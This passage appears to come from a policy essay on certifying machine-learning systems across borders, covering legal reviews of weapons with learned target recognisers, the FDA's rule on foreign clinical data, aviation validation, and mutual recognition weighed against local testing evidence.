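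The AI Act leaves weapons to international law, which requires a separate review. Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

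The word "acquires" means that buyers have this duty too. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross says that a buyer can't simply rely on the seller's view or on another state's review. A buyer therefore can't validate another state's review the way an aviation authority validates a foreign aircraft certificate, although it may take the seller's information into account.

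A review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I almost inevitably has to consider training data if the weapon has a learned target recogniser, although the article doesn't mention data. The protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that can't be directed at a specific military objective. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, which for a buyer means use on its own terrain and against its likely opponents. A recogniser that separates army trucks from civilian ones in the seller's tests may not do so on the buyer's roads.

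The buyer may never see the training images, because they can reveal how well the seller's sensors work and which foreign equipment the seller has photographed. Some of the images may also belong to a third country.

Tests can partly make up for this. A buyer can photograph its own civilian traffic and count how often the recogniser marks a civilian vehicle as military. If the recogniser makes no such mistakes on 300 independent images, its true rate of this error is below about 1%, at 95% confidence, for traffic like that in the images. Measuring how often the recogniser misses an opponent's vehicles is much harder, because the buyer may have no more pictures of them than the seller has.

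Without the data, the buyer also doesn't know where to look for faults. In Shaya's radar experiment, networks did fairly well on most vehicle types but failed on the ten for which they had no steep-angle training images. A buyer could easily test only the types that worked. The seller could reduce this risk without sharing any images by giving the buyer a table of how many training images it has for each vehicle type, viewing angle and kind of terrain. If even the table is too sensitive to share, an inspector both sides trust could check it. The AI Act's recitals already suggest something similar for civilian products. A passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya lets developers use certified outside services to verify their data governance.

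Retraining adds another difficulty, because the Red Cross guide says that states should review a weapon again after it is modified. If developers retrain a recogniser every few days to keep up with new camouflage, it would need either very fast reviews or an agreed limit on how much it may change without a new review.

### The American rule on foreign clinical data

In the US, a company that wants to sell a medical device in the highest risk class normally needs premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Section 814.15 of the FDA's regulations allows approval on foreign clinical data alone if the data apply to the US population and US medical practice, the investigators are of recognised competence, and the FDA can satisfy itself that the data are valid, by inspecting the site if necessary.

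The reference to medical practice matters because a device can perform differently in two countries even if the patients' bodies are alike. Suppose software detects 90% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. In a foreign trial, doctors used it only on patients with symptoms, 20% of whom had the disease. American doctors plan to use it for general screening, where 2% of those screened have it.

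| Per 1,000 people | Foreign trial | US screening |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 27% |

The software's two error rates are the same in both columns. The change comes from which people doctors choose to test. Statisticians call this a label shift, which means that the share of people with the disease changes, but the patterns in the software's input data stay the same among sick people and among healthy people. Comparing American and foreign patients with the same disease would not reveal this shift.

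None of the three conditions depends on whether a foreign regulator has approved the device. Aviation validation is nearly the reverse, since it relies on the first authority's findings and includes no standard check of where the data apply. An aviation version of the rule might require that the data apply to local traffic and air traffic control. The comparison of TCAS encounters would have raised doubts about whether the data applied to local traffic, because level flight was much more common in the American encounters than in the European ones.

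The rule has limits as a model. "Applicable" is no more precise than "sufficiently representative", so the FDA still has to use its judgement. Also, most AI-based devices reach the US market by a less demanding route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

### Recognition or local evidence

Manufacturers have good reasons to want one approval that counts everywhere. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that repeating certification would raise costs so much that companies would probably give up on machine learning in aircraft. They give no figures, and they work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all benefit if authorities accepted approvals from abroad. Still, repeating certification would add costs, and these would be hardest to recover in small countries, where a manufacturer has few customers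 to pay for local tests.

Delaying approval can also lead to deaths. EUROCONTROL's estimates imply about one mid-air collision every ten years in Europe with TCAS. If the lower risk ratio of ACAS Xa carried over fully to real flights, each year of flying with TCAS instead would mean about 0.02 extra collisions. Airlines replace equipment gradually, so a year's delay in approval would add less than that, but still more than zero.

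The case for local evidence is that a certificate covers only the conditions that the first authority and the manufacturer thought of. If neither thought of snow, a second authority that checks only the documents will miss it too. A test flight at a snowy airport includes snow even if nobody listed it. Finland's authority, which deals with ice every winter, raised questions about icy roads after its Dutch counterpart had already approved Tesla's system.

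Local tests are much worse at finding rare failures than common ones. An authority that watches 300 landings has a good chance of noticing that a system can't handle the country's runways, but almost no chance of noticing a fault that appears once in 100,000 landings. A government could also demand local tests to protect its own companies from foreign competitors.

The two approaches would require different things of a manufacturer:

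| Stage | Mutual recognition | Local evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | An ODD, data records and tests that meet a standard both authorities accept | The same for the home authority |
| Each new country | The certificate, and an argument that conditions there lie within the ODD | Recordings from the country, correct answers for a test sample, and results for each condition |
| Conditions outside the ODD | New data, a wider ODD and the first authority's approval of the change | New data, probably retraining, and further local tests |
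| After approval | Reports of failures, shared between authorities | Monitoring in each country |

A manufacturer that retrains a system for one country must either retest the new version everywhere or maintain a separate version for each market. With separate versions, a good record in one country becomes weaker evidence for the others, as RDW warned about Tesla's American and European software.

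Authorities can combine the two approaches by accepting foreign evidence on whatever doesn't depend on place and asking for local evidence on the rest. EUROCONTROL did this when it tested ACAS Xa's advice on European traffic but accepted the FAA's validation of the tracking software. This can avoid a lot of repeated testing. In the calculation based on Dietterich's proposal, a full set of 200 scenarios with 3,000 tests each takes 600,000 tests, so repeating it in ten more countries would take six million. If only ten scenarios differ in each country, testing just those would take 300,000 tests across all ten countries.

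For this to work, the manufacturer has to break down its data and results by condition, because the second authority couldn't tell from a single average which scenarios to repeat. Whoever lists the differences may also overlook one, such as snow. Adding a modest trial under ordinary local conditions to the selected tests would give some protection against such omissions.
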